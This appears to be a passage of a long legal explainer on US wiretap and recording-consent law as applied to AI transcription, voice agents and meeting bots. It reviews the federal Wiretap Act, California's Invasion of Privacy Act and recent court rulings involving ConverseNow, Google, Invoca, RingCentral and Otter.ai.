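# Recording-consent law and AI transcription of conversations

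## What recording-consent law requires and how AI transcription captures speech

Recording-consent laws determine who must agree before someone may record, or listen in on, a private conversation. In the United States, most of them are wiretapping and eavesdropping statutes. The two that matter most for AI transcription date from 1967 and 1968, when legislators had telephone taps, hidden microphones and tape recorders in mind. Plaintiffs now sue under them over AI note-takers, which transcribe a conversation and usually summarize it with a language model, and over related tools that answer a restaurant's phone or draft a doctor's notes. Usually one person or business turns the software on, and the other speakers may not know about it.

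Whether recording a conversation is lawful depends first on how many of the speakers must agree. A one-party consent rule requires only one participant to agree, who may be the person making the recording, while an all-party consent rule requires every participant to agree. Many people call all-party consent "two-party consent", which is misleading because in a meeting of eight people, all eight must agree.

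### Which states require everyone's consent

Federal law requires consent from only one party to a conversation, but states may set stricter rules. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in its *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide*, sorts the states as follows.

| Rule | States |
|---|---|
| All parties, for most conversations | California, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, Washington |
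| All parties in person, one party by phone | Missouri, Oregon |
| All parties by phone, one party in person | Connecticut, Nevada |
| All parties in particularly private places, otherwise one | Hawaii, Maine |
| No state recording law, so only the federal rule applies | Vermont |
| One party | The remaining states, among them New York and Texas |

Other lists are shorter or longer. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) names nine all-party states and leaves out Delaware and Michigan. The Reporters Committee includes Michigan but notes that the state requires everyone's consent at least when the person recording is not part of the conversation. A list that covers only recording by participants could reasonably omit Michigan.

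The statutes also differ in what they forbid, so the label "all-party" covers several distinct rules. Massachusetts bans "secret" recording but does not demand explicit consent, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Recording Phone Calls, Conversations, Meetings and Hearings*. The same guide notes that a 2014 ruling found Illinois's statute unconstitutional, though later lists include Illinois again. Oxford University Press' *States That Require Consent of All Parties for Taping* contrasts Maryland, which requires everyone's consent for taping a conversation, with California, whose main recording section applies only to confidential conversations. A business can start with these lists, but it has to read a state's statute to know its position there.

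### The federal Wiretap Act

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to electronic communications in 1986 through the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The original act's findings, reprinted under the chapter's *Definitions* section in the U.S. Code, describe extensive wiretapping without the consent of any party to the conversation. Public and private parties were using the intercepted conversations as evidence in court. Congress also wanted to keep wiretaps available against organized crime, under a judge's supervision. The danger described in these findings is an outsider listening without any speaker's consent. A one-party consent rule addresses that danger and leaves participants free to record.

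Under the same definitions, "intercept" means to acquire the contents of a wire, electronic or oral communication through a device. "Contents" means any information about the substance or meaning of what someone communicated, which covers a transcript and probably a summary. The original text covered only "aural" acquisition, but Congress added the words "or other" in 1986, so software that turns speech into text without any person hearing it now fits the definition more easily. The definition of "device" excludes hearing aids and ordinary telephone equipment in ordinary business use.

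The act's protection also depends on whether people are talking remotely or in person. A remark in a video call is normally a wire communication, because a human voice travels at least part of the way over a cable or similar connection. A remark made in person is an oral communication, which the act protects only if the speaker expects that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation.

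Timing also affects whether transcription counts as interception. *Definition—"Intercept"*, an archived manual entry from the Criminal Division of the U.S. Department of Justice, limits interception to acquiring a communication as it happens. The federal appeals court for California reads the act the same way for wire communications. Live transcription meets that condition, but it is less clear that a service receiving an old audio file does. Whoever made the file may have met it.

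*Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a section of the U.S. Code, sets out the ban and its exceptions. A private person may intercept a conversation if they are a party to it or have the prior consent of one party, unless their purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Lawyers call this limit the crime-tort exception, and the people suing the note-taking company Otter.ai argue that using their speech to train its software falls within it. The act also forbids anyone to disclose or use the contents of a conversation if they know, or have reason to know, that the contents came from an illegal interception, so passing on a summary could be a further offense.

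A violation carries up to five years in prison. In a civil suit, section 2520, as reproduced by Justia, gives the judge discretion to award the larger of two sums: the plaintiff's actual damages plus any profits the violator made, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages are $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater. According to amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the $10,000 minimum had been $1,000 until 1986, and Congress last amended the section in 2018 without changing these amounts.

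### The California Invasion of Privacy Act

California allowed telephone calls to be recorded with one party's consent until 1967, as the California Supreme Court recounted in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002). That year the legislature passed the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), declaring that new eavesdropping devices had created a serious threat to "the free exercise of personal liberties". Jesse Unruh, the Assembly speaker and the bill's principal author, gave a more concrete reason, which the same court quoted in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). He said that someone could secretly record a face-to-face conversation, and the other person could suffer for it privately or in business with no legal recourse. He gave the committee advertisements for eavesdropping equipment to show how widely available it had become. Congress's findings concern eavesdropping by outsiders, but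 Unruh was also worried about recording by a party to the conversation, and the requirement that all parties consent follows from that concern.

Three sections of the act bear on AI transcription, and each has its own elements.

Section 631 is the wiretapping section. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), divided it into four clauses:

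1. intentionally tapping a telephone line or making an unauthorized connection with it;
2. willfully reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit, or as someone sends or receives it in California, without the consent of all parties;
3. using information obtained in either of those ways;
4. aiding, employing or conspiring with someone who does any of these things.

A plaintiff needs to prove a violation of only one clause of section 631, but the third clause depends on a violation of the first or second. California courts exempt the parties to a conversation because, they reason, nobody can secretly listen to words addressed to them. Section 631 can therefore apply to a software vendor only if the vendor is an outsider rather than a mere tool of its customer. To decide this, some courts ask whether the vendor uses the conversation for its own purposes, while others ask whether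 it is able to. Under the fourth clause, a business that brings in the vendor can also be liable.

The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) applies to participants in a conversation as well as outsiders. It makes it an offense to intentionally use a recording or amplifying device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication without everyone's consent, whether in person or by telephone. Under the test in *Flanagan*, a conversation is confidential if one party has an objectively reasonable expectation that no one is overhearing or recording it, even if the subject isn't secret. This can cover a routine budget meeting but not a speech at a public gathering. Some AI tools transcribe live and keep no audio, so it is unclear whether they "record" a conversation under the statute.

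Section 632.7 drops the confidentiality requirement for calls that involve a cellular or cordless telephone. California added it in 1992, after two earlier amendments that covered only malicious interception of such calls, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*. A plaintiff has to show that the call was intercepted or recorded without the consent of everyone on it. Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications* reports that the state's supreme court ruled on April 1, 2021, that the section applies to parties to a call as well as outsiders. If a participant dials into a meeting from a mobile phone, section 632.7 may cover that part of the conversation. It is less certain whether the section applies to a video meeting between laptops.

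One of CIPA's exceptions allows a participant to record secretly to gather evidence of extortion, kidnapping, bribery or a violent felony by the other party.

California Penal Code section 637.2 now entitles an injured person to the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times any actual damages, and the plaintiff need not have suffered actual damages. FindLaw's text, current as of January 2025, gives the same figures. The version that the court quoted in *Kearney* lacked the words "per violation", which favor plaintiffs who were on several calls. Unruh thought private suits were "perhaps the most effective enforcement mechanism available", and the present volume of litigation supports that view.

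A 2026 reform did not change these sections. Senate Bill 690, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, ends private suits over websites and apps under CIPA's pen-register and trap-and-trace provisions, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). Those provisions concern devices that log whom someone contacts, whereas AI transcription captures what people say. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that Newsom urged the legislature to extend the ban to other website-tracking claims.

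### Express consent, implied consent and notice

Participants can consent expressly, by saying or writing "yes" (for example, in a roll call at the start of a meeting), or implicitly, by continuing to talk after they learn of the recording. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press considers it generally legal to record people who keep talking after a warning, or to record a face-to-face interview with the device in plain view, but it still advises reporters to record the person's spoken agreement. The Digital Media Law Project says only that continuing to participate after learning of the recording might be enough in some states that require everyone's consent.

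In California, it is fairly clear that notice protects a business that makes an ordinary recording. The court in *Kearney* wrote that a business does not violate section 632 if it adequately tells everyone at the start of a call that it intends to record. Anyone who objects can hang up, so staying on the line can count as consent. The call also isn't confidential, because after the notice no one can reasonably expect not to be recorded. The recorder therefore has two defenses under section 632. Sections 631 and 632.7 don't require the call to be confidential, so under them notice protects the recorder only if it establishes consent.

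Failing to announce a recording may count against the person making it. In *Kearney*, brokers had persuaded a lower court that clients know, or ought to know, that financial firms record their calls. The California Supreme Court found the opposite inference equally plausible, because Californians are used to a warning and may assume that a call without one is not being recorded. Similar reasoning could apply to AI note-takers, since their widespread use does not show that a particular speaker expected one.

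Neither federal law nor section 632 prescribes specific wording for a recording notice. The reasoning in *Kearney* suggests that a notice must reach every participant before recording starts and state plainly that recording will take place. The Federal Communications Commission applies a comparable rule to broadcasters. It upheld a $4,000 fine against a station whose radio host did not tell local officials until halfway through a call that he meant to broadcast it, even though they kept talking after he told them.

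AI transcription complicates consent because a person who agrees to let a colleague keep a recording has not obviously agreed to let a software company receive the conversation, analyze it and train a model on it. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) therefore advises providers to disclose how the tool records and uses audio, including any use for AI training. The Bloomberg Government article suggests spoken scripts, wording in calendar invitations and on-screen banners, with procedures for people who join late, object or withdraw their consent. The law is unsettled, and courts may end up requiring less than this, but a notice that mentions only "recording" is a weak basis for claiming consent to everything a vendor does afterwards.

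### Meetings that cross state lines

An online meeting can easily include people in both one-party and all-party states. Federal law does not settle the conflict between those states' laws, since Congress left states free to adopt stricter rules than its own. *Kearney* is the leading California decision on how to resolve that conflict.

Salomon Smith Barney, a national brokerage, had employees in Atlanta who allegedly taped calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia allows a participant to record, and California does not. The plaintiffs wanted damages for the past calls and an order against future ones. To decide which law governed, the court went through the three steps of California's "governmental interest" analysis:

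- *Do the laws differ?* They did, and each applied to a call with one end in its own state.
- *Does each state have an interest in applying its own law?* California wanted to protect residents speaking within its borders. Georgia had an interest in shielding people who had relied on Georgia law while acting in Georgia.
- *Which state's interest would suffer more if its law gave way?* California's, the court concluded. Companies could otherwise escape the statute by placing their telephone staff elsewhere, and firms based in California would compete at a disadvantage. Georgia would lose little, because nothing in its law requires secret recording and the brokerage could go on taping every call as long as it gave notice.

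The court therefore applied California law but did not allow damages for past taping, because earlier decisions had disagreed about interstate calls and a business could reasonably have relied on Georgia's rule. The clients could still seek an order against future secret taping. The decision removed the uncertainty about which rule applied, so a company that secretly records Californians today would have trouble avoiding damages on the same grounds.

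Other states differ on which state's law applies. A Florida appeals court applied Florida's all-party rule to a recording made in Georgia, while federal judges in Massachusetts applied the law of the place where the recording was made. That law still controls in many states, according to the Bloomberg Government article. The Reporters Committee advises journalists to assume that the stricter law will apply, since the injured person may be able to choose where to sue.

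*Kearney* concerned a brokerage that routinely taped telephone calls with its customers, which differs from a single video meeting among colleagues. The brokerage could identify Californians by caller ID, but a meeting host may not know where the other participants are. The court answered a similar objection by observing that an employee could ask clients where they were calling from. A host can also ask, or give everyone the same notice.

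### From microphone to summary

AI transcription is a chain of steps, and several of them have legal consequences of their own.

A microphone turns sound into a digital signal, or the software takes the signal from the meeting's audio stream. A speech-recognition model then converts the signal into text. According to Morrison Foerster, this often happens in real time on a provider's servers. When it does, the words leave the participants' machines during the conversation, which is the basis for claims that a vendor intercepted them live. Speech recognition also makes mistakes, and in a 2024 case a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatically generated transcripts because they contained errors.

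Next, the software works out who spoke. If the meeting platform delivers each participant's audio separately, the software can label the text by account. Otherwise, it groups passages that appear to come from the same voice, based on how they sound. Many AI note-takers create a distinctive acoustic signature for each speaker, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press report. Such a signature may amount to a voiceprint, a numerical profile that can identify a person. Some states regulate voiceprints separately from recording.

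A language model then reads the labeled transcript and writes a summary, often with a list of tasks. The provider may store some or all of the audio, transcript and summary, and participants seldom know for how long. Stored notes can reach people who weren't in the meeting, for example when the other side in a lawsuit demands documents. Some companies also use transcripts and recordings to train their models, or resell the data. Training matters in consent cases because it gives the provider a purpose separate from the service the customer asked for.

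### Four ways of capturing speech, and what the others see

The steps after capture are broadly alike across products. The capture itself varies, and with it the chance that anyone else notices.

A **meeting bot** joins an online meeting as a participant, so others see an extra name in the attendee list, often one that identifies it as an AI note-taker. This gives some notice, but the name is easy to miss in a large meeting, and people who dial in by phone can't see the list. Participants also can't tell from the name alone where their words are sent.

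**Device-audio capture** runs on one user's computer and takes sound from its microphone and speakers. Nothing joins the meeting, so the other participants see no sign of it unless the user tells them or the product sends a message on the user's behalf.

A **platform's built-in feature** is part of the meeting service. Zoom and Google Meet tell users when recording is under way, typically with an on-screen message. This makes implied consent easier to argue, since everyone in the meeting gets the warning from the service they are all using. But the form and timing of notices vary with the platform and its settings, as do the controls. Some systems let any participant pause the transcription, while others let only the host do so. An outside note-taker can also draw audio from a platform through a software connection, without appearing as a participant. People in the meeting then see only whatever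 notice the platform or the note-taker provides.

A **wearable or room microphone** picks up speech from the air. People in the room may see a device on the table or a pendant on someone's shirt without recognizing it as a recorder, and remote participants don't see it. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Associated Press that with such personal devices, "You hope the other person would tell you". The plain-view rule for face-to-face interviews helps the wearer only if the others know the device is a recorder.

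### One meeting under two laws

Suppose eight people, all in California, hold a confidential online meeting. The host turns on an AI note-taker and consents to it recording and transcribing the conversation. The other seven receive no notice and don't know about it.

Under the Wiretap Act, the host's prior consent is enough, so neither the host nor the vendor has broken the federal ban. The seven recover nothing unless they prove that the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or a tort. If they prove that, the court could award each of them $10,000 in statutory damages for that one day, or $70,000 in total.

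Under CIPA, the host's consent covers only the host. If each of the seven proves one violation, the damages total $35,000 (7 × $5,000), and none of them has to show any loss. Actual damages would increase a person's award only if their loss exceeded about $1,667, because three times the loss would then be more than $5,000.

The figure depends on its assumptions. If the same group met weekly for 13 weeks and a court counted each meeting as a separate violation for each person, the total would reach $455,000. If only three of the seven were in California, and the others had no claim under their own states' laws, it would fall to $15,000. If the host had announced the recording at the start and all seven had stayed, the claim against the host under section 632 would probably fail. The claim against the vendor under section 631 would depend on whether the vendor counts as an outsider and on how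 much the announcement disclosed. For a provider whose software is used in thousands of meetings, even the smallest of these sums becomes large in a class action, a suit that one or a few people bring on behalf of everyone in the same position.

### What a ruling on a motion to dismiss decides

Many rulings on AI transcription decide a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end the case before anyone has gathered evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, but does not accept bare conclusions. The judge then considers whether the alleged facts, taken together, make a plausible claim under the statute.

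In *Taylor*, Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's restaurant and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice supplied by ConverseNow. Judge Susan Illston denied ConverseNow's motion in August 2025. She settled some points of law for that case, such as the test for whether a vendor is an outsider, but she did not find that ConverseNow had illegally intercepted the call. On confidentiality, she held only that sharing personal and financial details was enough "at least at the pleading stage". ConverseNow could still dispute the facts, and other judges of the same court can read the statute differently.

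A ruling for the defendant can be just as provisional. It means that the claim fails even if the whole complaint is true, but judges usually let the plaintiff amend the complaint unless no added facts could save it. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a California case about chat software, the judge found in 2023 that the complaint did not show that Salesforce could use the conversations for its own purposes. After the plaintiff added allegations about training AI models, the same court let the claim proceed in 2024.

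## AI on business phone calls: is the vendor a tool or an eavesdropper?

Businesses use AI on their phone lines in two main ways. A voice agent answers the call and talks to the customer, as ConverseNow's did for Domino's. An analysis tool transcribes the call while the customer talks to an employee, and sometimes suggests replies or rates the customer's mood. In both cases, the customer's words reach the software vendor, a separate company from the business she called.

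In California, most of these cases depend on whether the AI vendor counts as an outsider to the call under section 631 of CIPA. A vendor that counts as a participant's tool shares the participant's exemption. The business that hired the vendor is then not liable under section 631 either, because a business can be liable for aiding a wiretap only if someone else committed one. A caller who loses on this point may still have a claim under section 632, but only if the conversation was confidential.

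### The tape recorder and the listening friend

California judges start from two disputes between individuals. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own phone call through a jack in his telephone and later played the tape to someone else. A state appeals court held that he had not violated section 631, because the other speaker knew the man was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen on an extension while she talked to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the friend could be liable despite having one speaker's permission. The court reasoned that relaying a conversation live to an "unannounced second auditor" differs from repeating it afterwards, because the speaker loses control over who hears his words firsthand.

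An AI vendor resembles both the recorder and the friend. One of the speakers uses its software, just as one of them used the recorder. But the vendor is also a separate company that receives the caller's words as they are spoken and may use them for its own purposes.

### Where the two tests came from

Both tests grew out of lawsuits over websites. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), visitors to Noom's site sued over "session replay" software, which records typing, clicks and scrolling so the site's owner can play the visit back. The judge held that the software's vendor, FullStory, was an extension of Noom because it stored the data for Noom to analyze and the visitors had not alleged that FullStory used the data for itself. Under this *extension test*, a vendor is a tool of its customer unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes.

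In *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023), Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that reading. Software from ActiveProspect had recorded Florentino Javier filling in a form for a life-insurance quote. Breyer saw two problems with the extension test. The third clause of section 631 already penalizes using intercepted information, so requiring use under the second clause, which bans reading a communication in transit, would make the third redundant. And in *Ribas*, the California Supreme Court had not considered what the friend intended to do with what she heard.

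Breyer asked instead whether the vendor could use its record of a conversation for any purpose other than its customer's. Under this *capability test*, a vendor that could do so is a third party, even if it never does. Javier alleged that ActiveProspect, unlike a tape recorder, had this ability. ActiveProspect objected that Javier would have had no claim if the insurance site had written the same software in-house. Breyer agreed, and replied that under section 631 "it has always mattered who is holding the tape recorder".

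Later judges adopted Breyer's reasoning, but it did not decide Javier's case. Breyer dismissed the claim, with permission to amend, because Javier had waited about fifteen months to sue and CIPA allows only one year.

### The call to Domino's

When Eliza Taylor phoned Domino's to order pizza, ConverseNow's servers took the call. The automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she believed that only Domino's was on the line.

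Taylor took most of her evidence of what ConverseNow did with such calls from the company's own publicity. ConverseNow said its system operated in more than a thousand stores in 43 states and learned from millions of live conversations a month, to the benefit of "new and existing partners alike". Human agents sometimes listened in to finish complicated orders, which also trained the software to handle similar ones. The privacy policy listed improving the company's products and advertisements among the uses of the information.

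ConverseNow argued that it was only an extension of Domino's. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the capability test and found that Taylor's allegations met it. They would probably have been sufficient under the extension test too, because Taylor alleged that ConverseNow used the calls to improve its product. Illston distinguished the ability to use a conversation, which makes a vendor an outsider, from actual use, which can be a further violation under the third clause.

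ConverseNow also said it could not have intercepted the call, because Domino's had made it a party by routing the call to its servers. Illston answered that customers dial Domino's and think they are talking to Domino's. This is the least secure part of her order. By Taylor's own account, she was speaking to ConverseNow's agent, and another judge could find it strange to call that eavesdropping. Illston's answer depends on who the caller believed was on the line, but federal courts applying the Wiretap Act tend to ask only who took part in the conversation, even if the caller meant to reach someone else. A background tool such as Google's does not raise this difficulty, because the other party is plainly a human employee.

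To establish intent, Taylor had to show that ConverseNow meant to intercept calls, but not that it meant to exploit them. Software "custom-tailored" for the Domino's phone system was enough to show intent to intercept.

The section 632 claim depended on whether the call was confidential. ConverseNow told the court that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston focused on the card number and address Taylor had given, and distinguished an earlier case about a Home Depot chat in which the customer had shared no financial details. By that logic, someone who orders the same pizza by phone but pays cash at the counter has a weaker claim. That does not fit well with the *Flanagan* test, which does not require the subject to be sensitive.

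### Google, Invoca and the difference the test makes

Google's Cloud Contact Center AI can answer a company's customer-service calls or give the employee who answers them a live transcript and suggested replies. Callers to companies that used it, including Verizon, sued Google in *Ambriz v. Google*. Google called its product "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. Judge Rita Lin at first agreed that an exemption in CIPA applied and dismissed the case in June 2024 with permission to amend, as ClassAction.org reported in *Google’s Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*.

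The court allowed the amended complaint to proceed on February 10, 2025. The law firm Goodwin reports that Google argued that it could train its models on the calls only with its business customers' permission, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it did so. The court, following *Javier*, held that the ability to use the calls was enough. It also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Google learned what callers were saying before its customer did or at the same time, which met the requirement that the reading happen in transit.

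The choice of test matters most in *Ambriz*. Under *Graham*, Google would have had a good chance of winning, because the plaintiffs relied on what Google could do.

The choice of test mattered less in *Valencia v. Invoca*, decided on November 17, 2025. Invoca analyzes customer calls for AT&T, and Judge Hernán Vera of the federal court for the Central District of California let a suit against it by AT&T subscribers proceed. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that he adopted the capability test but also found that the plaintiffs had alleged actual use. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025) describes the ruling only in terms of actual use. *Software Provider Can't Shake Suit Over AT&T Call Recordings* (Grande, 2025) reports that Vera relied on two recent district court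 decisions. Courts are building this body of rulings partly by citing one another, and all of these rulings were on motions to dismiss.

### Does "this call will be recorded" cover the AI?

Taylor heard no warning, but many callers do. Whether a warning protects the vendor is a separate question from whether the vendor is an outsider.

An earlier suit against Invoca gives the clearest answer so far. Customers of the television companies DISH and DirecTV had heard that the companies would record their calls for "quality assurance", and in DISH's case also for "training purposes". In *Busby v. Invoca, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that these messages neither requested nor obtained consent for Invoca to record the calls in the way the plaintiffs alleged. Invoca claimed the right to use call data to market and enhance its own services. (A caller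 who hears "training purposes" is likely to think of new employees.)

The judge in *Busby* also let the section 632 claim proceed, reasoning that the callers expected their conversations to be confidential from Invoca. That reasoning is open to challenge. He quoted the half of the statute's definition that protects what a speaker wants to keep between the parties, but the other half excludes any conversation that the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record, without specifying who does the recording. That exclusion fairly easily applies to a caller who has just heard a recording notice.

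*Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in a California state court in July 2026, raises this question for voice agents. The plaintiff phoned a Chipotle restaurant and was told the call "will be recorded", but not by whom or for what purpose. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarizes her allegations that SoundHound's agent answered, transcribed the conversation live, and took her name and card number. SoundHound allegedly kept the information to improve its models and shared call data with outside contractors. She quotes its privacy policy to argue that the company acts for itself.

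The notice affects each of her three CIPA claims differently. It weakens the section 632 claim, for the reason just given. It weakens the section 632.7 claim less, because that section has no confidentiality requirement. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) calls this a significantly lower threshold. The notice helps SoundHound against the section 632.7 claim only if staying on the line amounted to consent, which is plausible for recording alone. Under section 631, SoundHound needs the caller's consent to its own part in the call as well as to the restaurant's recording.

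*Javier* supports the plaintiff on this last point. Judge Breyer held that someone who knows a website is collecting his answers may have consented to collection by the website but not by its vendor. He also was not persuaded that businesses can't practicably disclose every tool, since websites already ask visitors for consent to cookies. A greeting could state in one sentence that an AI company is handling the call and will use the recording to improve its products.

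Under the present rulings, a bare recording notice probably covers the business's own recording and may cover a transcript made only for that business, but it offers poor protection for a vendor's independent use. A business could fairly reply that callers know companies hire contractors, and no California appellate ruling among these cases has settled how much detail a greeting needs. Even a vague notice can start the time limit for suing. Breyer held that the website's privacy policy, which said it might use outside vendors to monitor activity, was enough to start Javier's one-year period.

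### The federal exception for communication providers

Megan Lisota's case had the opposite outcome. Over two years she called an Illinois dental practice, Tru Family Dental, several times to ask about appointments. The practice's support company, Heartland Dental, had moved its clinics onto a phone system from RingCentral. RingCentral's AI transcribed and summarized calls, analyzed callers' tone and flagged missed chances to book a visit. Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral, and the Wiretap Act was the only law she relied on.

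The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed her claim on January 13, 2026. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC*, it applied the act's ordinary-course-of-business exception. The exception is part of the act's definition of "device". A person must use a device to intercept a communication, and the definition excludes equipment that a provider of a communication service uses in the ordinary course of its business. If the exclusion applies, there has been no interception, so consent is irrelevant.

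Courts disagree about how broadly to read the "ordinary course" exception. Some accept any legitimate business purpose, while others require that the interception either help provide the service or be incidental to providing it. Judge Lindsay Jenkins found that RingCentral satisfied even the narrower reading. It sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", which could not transcribe and analyze calls without listening to them. Using the calls to train its algorithms was, at minimum, incidental to the service, because training maintained and improved it. She contrasted this with Google's scanning of Gmail messages to target advertisements, which pay for an email service but are not part of running it. Other judges had placed that scanning outside the exception.

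Lisota filed an amended complaint on February 3 (JD Supra, *When AI Answers the Phone*). She now argued that the AI features are optional add-ons and not the core phone service (lawsnap, *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?*). Jenkins rejected this theory and dismissed the case on July 24, 2026, this time with prejudice, so Lisota cannot file the claim again (Becker's, *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*). Lisota had also argued that the defendants' reading would leave the exception without any limiting principle. Jenkins replied that the facts fell "well within the one that plainly exists" (quoted in Busch, *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*).

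Lisota's worry is partly justified. Jenkins relied on RingCentral's advertising to decide what its business was, so a phone company can widen its exemption by making AI analysis part of the product it sells. Her distinction between improving a service and advertising excludes some uses, but it still allows most kinds of model training.

The exception is also limited to providers of communication services. Lisota accepted that RingCentral was one because it supplied the phone line, so the case did not test this limit. A company that only analyzes calls carried by someone else would first have to show that it is a provider.

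*Taylor* and *Lisota* applied different statutes, so they do not conflict as a matter of law. But the judge in *Taylor* found that using callers' words to improve the product helped make ConverseNow an outsider under CIPA, while the judge in *Lisota* treated the same practice as an ordinary part of RingCentral's business. Farley and Saladrigas therefore expect future suits to concentrate in states whose wiretap laws offer a claim like CIPA's.

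Jenkins did not decide whether the clinic's consent would have protected the defendants anyway. If Heartland's staff answered the phone, Heartland was a party and could consent to RingCentral's listening. If the clinic's staff answered, the defendants would have needed to show that the clinic agreed to the AI through its contract with Heartland, which had its own contract with RingCentral.

### Showing a concrete harm

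A plaintiff in federal court must also have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. Lisota met this requirement before losing on the statute. Jenkins inferred that RingCentral had intercepted Lisota's calls along with all the others, and secret listening resembles a privacy invasion that courts have long recognized.

In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in *Thele v. Google*. The plaintiffs alleged that Google gained access to private communications by switching on Gemini AI features by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, its videoconferencing service. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or explained how that hurt them. They also lacked standing to seek an order against Google, since they could turn the features off. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's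 *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, and they have since done so.

A vendor's ability to use data may make it an outsider under section 631, but under *Thele* a plaintiff in federal court must still show that something happened to her own communications. A caller whose words appear in a transcript can do that more easily than an account holder who knows only that a feature was on. State courts can have looser standing rules, which is probably why the plaintiff in *Thompson* sued in one and left out the federal claim she might have made.

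### Would the capability test catch every cloud service?

The capability test seems to turn every cloud provider into an eavesdropper, because almost any company that stores customers' data can look at some of it. Judge Breyer came close to accepting the point about access in *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The vendor was again ActiveProspect, but this time he had evidence about how its software worked.

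ActiveProspect showed that it could not search its stored recordings by person or retrieve them in bulk, and that its license agreement barred it from using them for itself. But a few employees with "superuser" access could open a customer's account to fix problems. Breyer held that the company's policy had no bearing on its capability, and that superuser access was enough to leave the question of capability for a jury. Few cloud services could pass that test, since a vendor would probably have to run its software on the customer's own machines or encrypt the data so that only the customer could read it.

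ActiveProspect nevertheless won. Section 631 requires that the outsider read a communication, or try to learn its meaning, while it is in transit. Breyer found no evidence that ActiveProspect had done so. Its software collected clicks and keystrokes without interpreting them, then reassembled them later. The company's capabilities did not matter for this element.

The in-transit requirement thus protects a service that merely stores recordings. It offers much less protection to AI on phone calls, because a voice agent has to interpret the caller's words before it can reply, and a tool that suggests answers during a call has to interpret the conversation as it happens. Breyer held that reformatting email addresses and phone numbers was not reading, and a vendor might argue that turning speech into text is just as mechanical. That argument is weaker for software that summarizes calls or rates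 emotions, because Breyer stressed that ActiveProspect did not "analyze, summarize, or otherwise interpret" the data.

*Torres* also suggests that storing the audio and transcribing it after the caller hangs up could get around section 631. The caller would notice no difference, and the vendor would end up with the same transcript.

### Does the extension test let the contract decide?

Under the extension test, a vendor that works only for its customer is not an eavesdropper, which matches the ordinary sense of a tool. The test is weakest at the start of a case, because callers can't see inside a vendor's systems and have to rely on its website, terms and privacy policy, as Taylor did. A company that is candid about its training therefore gives plaintiffs the evidence they need, while one that says little may get the case dismissed before anyone can examine its servers.

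A vendor's contractual promise not to train on calls still has some value, because the business customer can enforce it and a vendor that broke it would be using the calls for itself and would fail the extension test. The capability test ignores such promises, so it gives vendors no legal reason to make them. But the caller is not a party to the contract, and the two companies can change it without telling her. In *Ambriz*, for example, Google argued that the permission it needed was its business customer's, which the caller had no part in giving or refusing.

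Breyer's reading fits the text of section 631 better, because the statute has a separate clause for use. But his reading works tolerably only if judges also require, as he did in *Torres*, proof that the vendor tried to understand the conversation while it was happening. When the federal appeals court for California reviewed *Javier* in 2022, it declined to decide whether ActiveProspect was a third party. In November 2025, Judge Vera still described the district courts as split.

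## Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai: bots that join the meeting

Any participant in an online meeting can bring in an AI vendor, whereas on a business phone line the business chooses it. The other participants may be patients, job applicants or customers who have never dealt with the vendor. Otter.ai, a company in Mountain View, California, sells a bot that a participant can add to a meeting. Four groups of plaintiffs sued Otter.ai in 2025, and in August 2026 a federal judge let their main claims go ahead. Fireflies.ai, which sells a similar bot, faces suits over its software's ability to recognize voices.

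### How Otter's bot enters a meeting

In March 2025 Otter announced it had more than 25 million users and over $100 million in annual recurring revenue. The complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc.* (2025), the first of the four suits, describes how the bot works, based largely on Otter's help pages and privacy policy.

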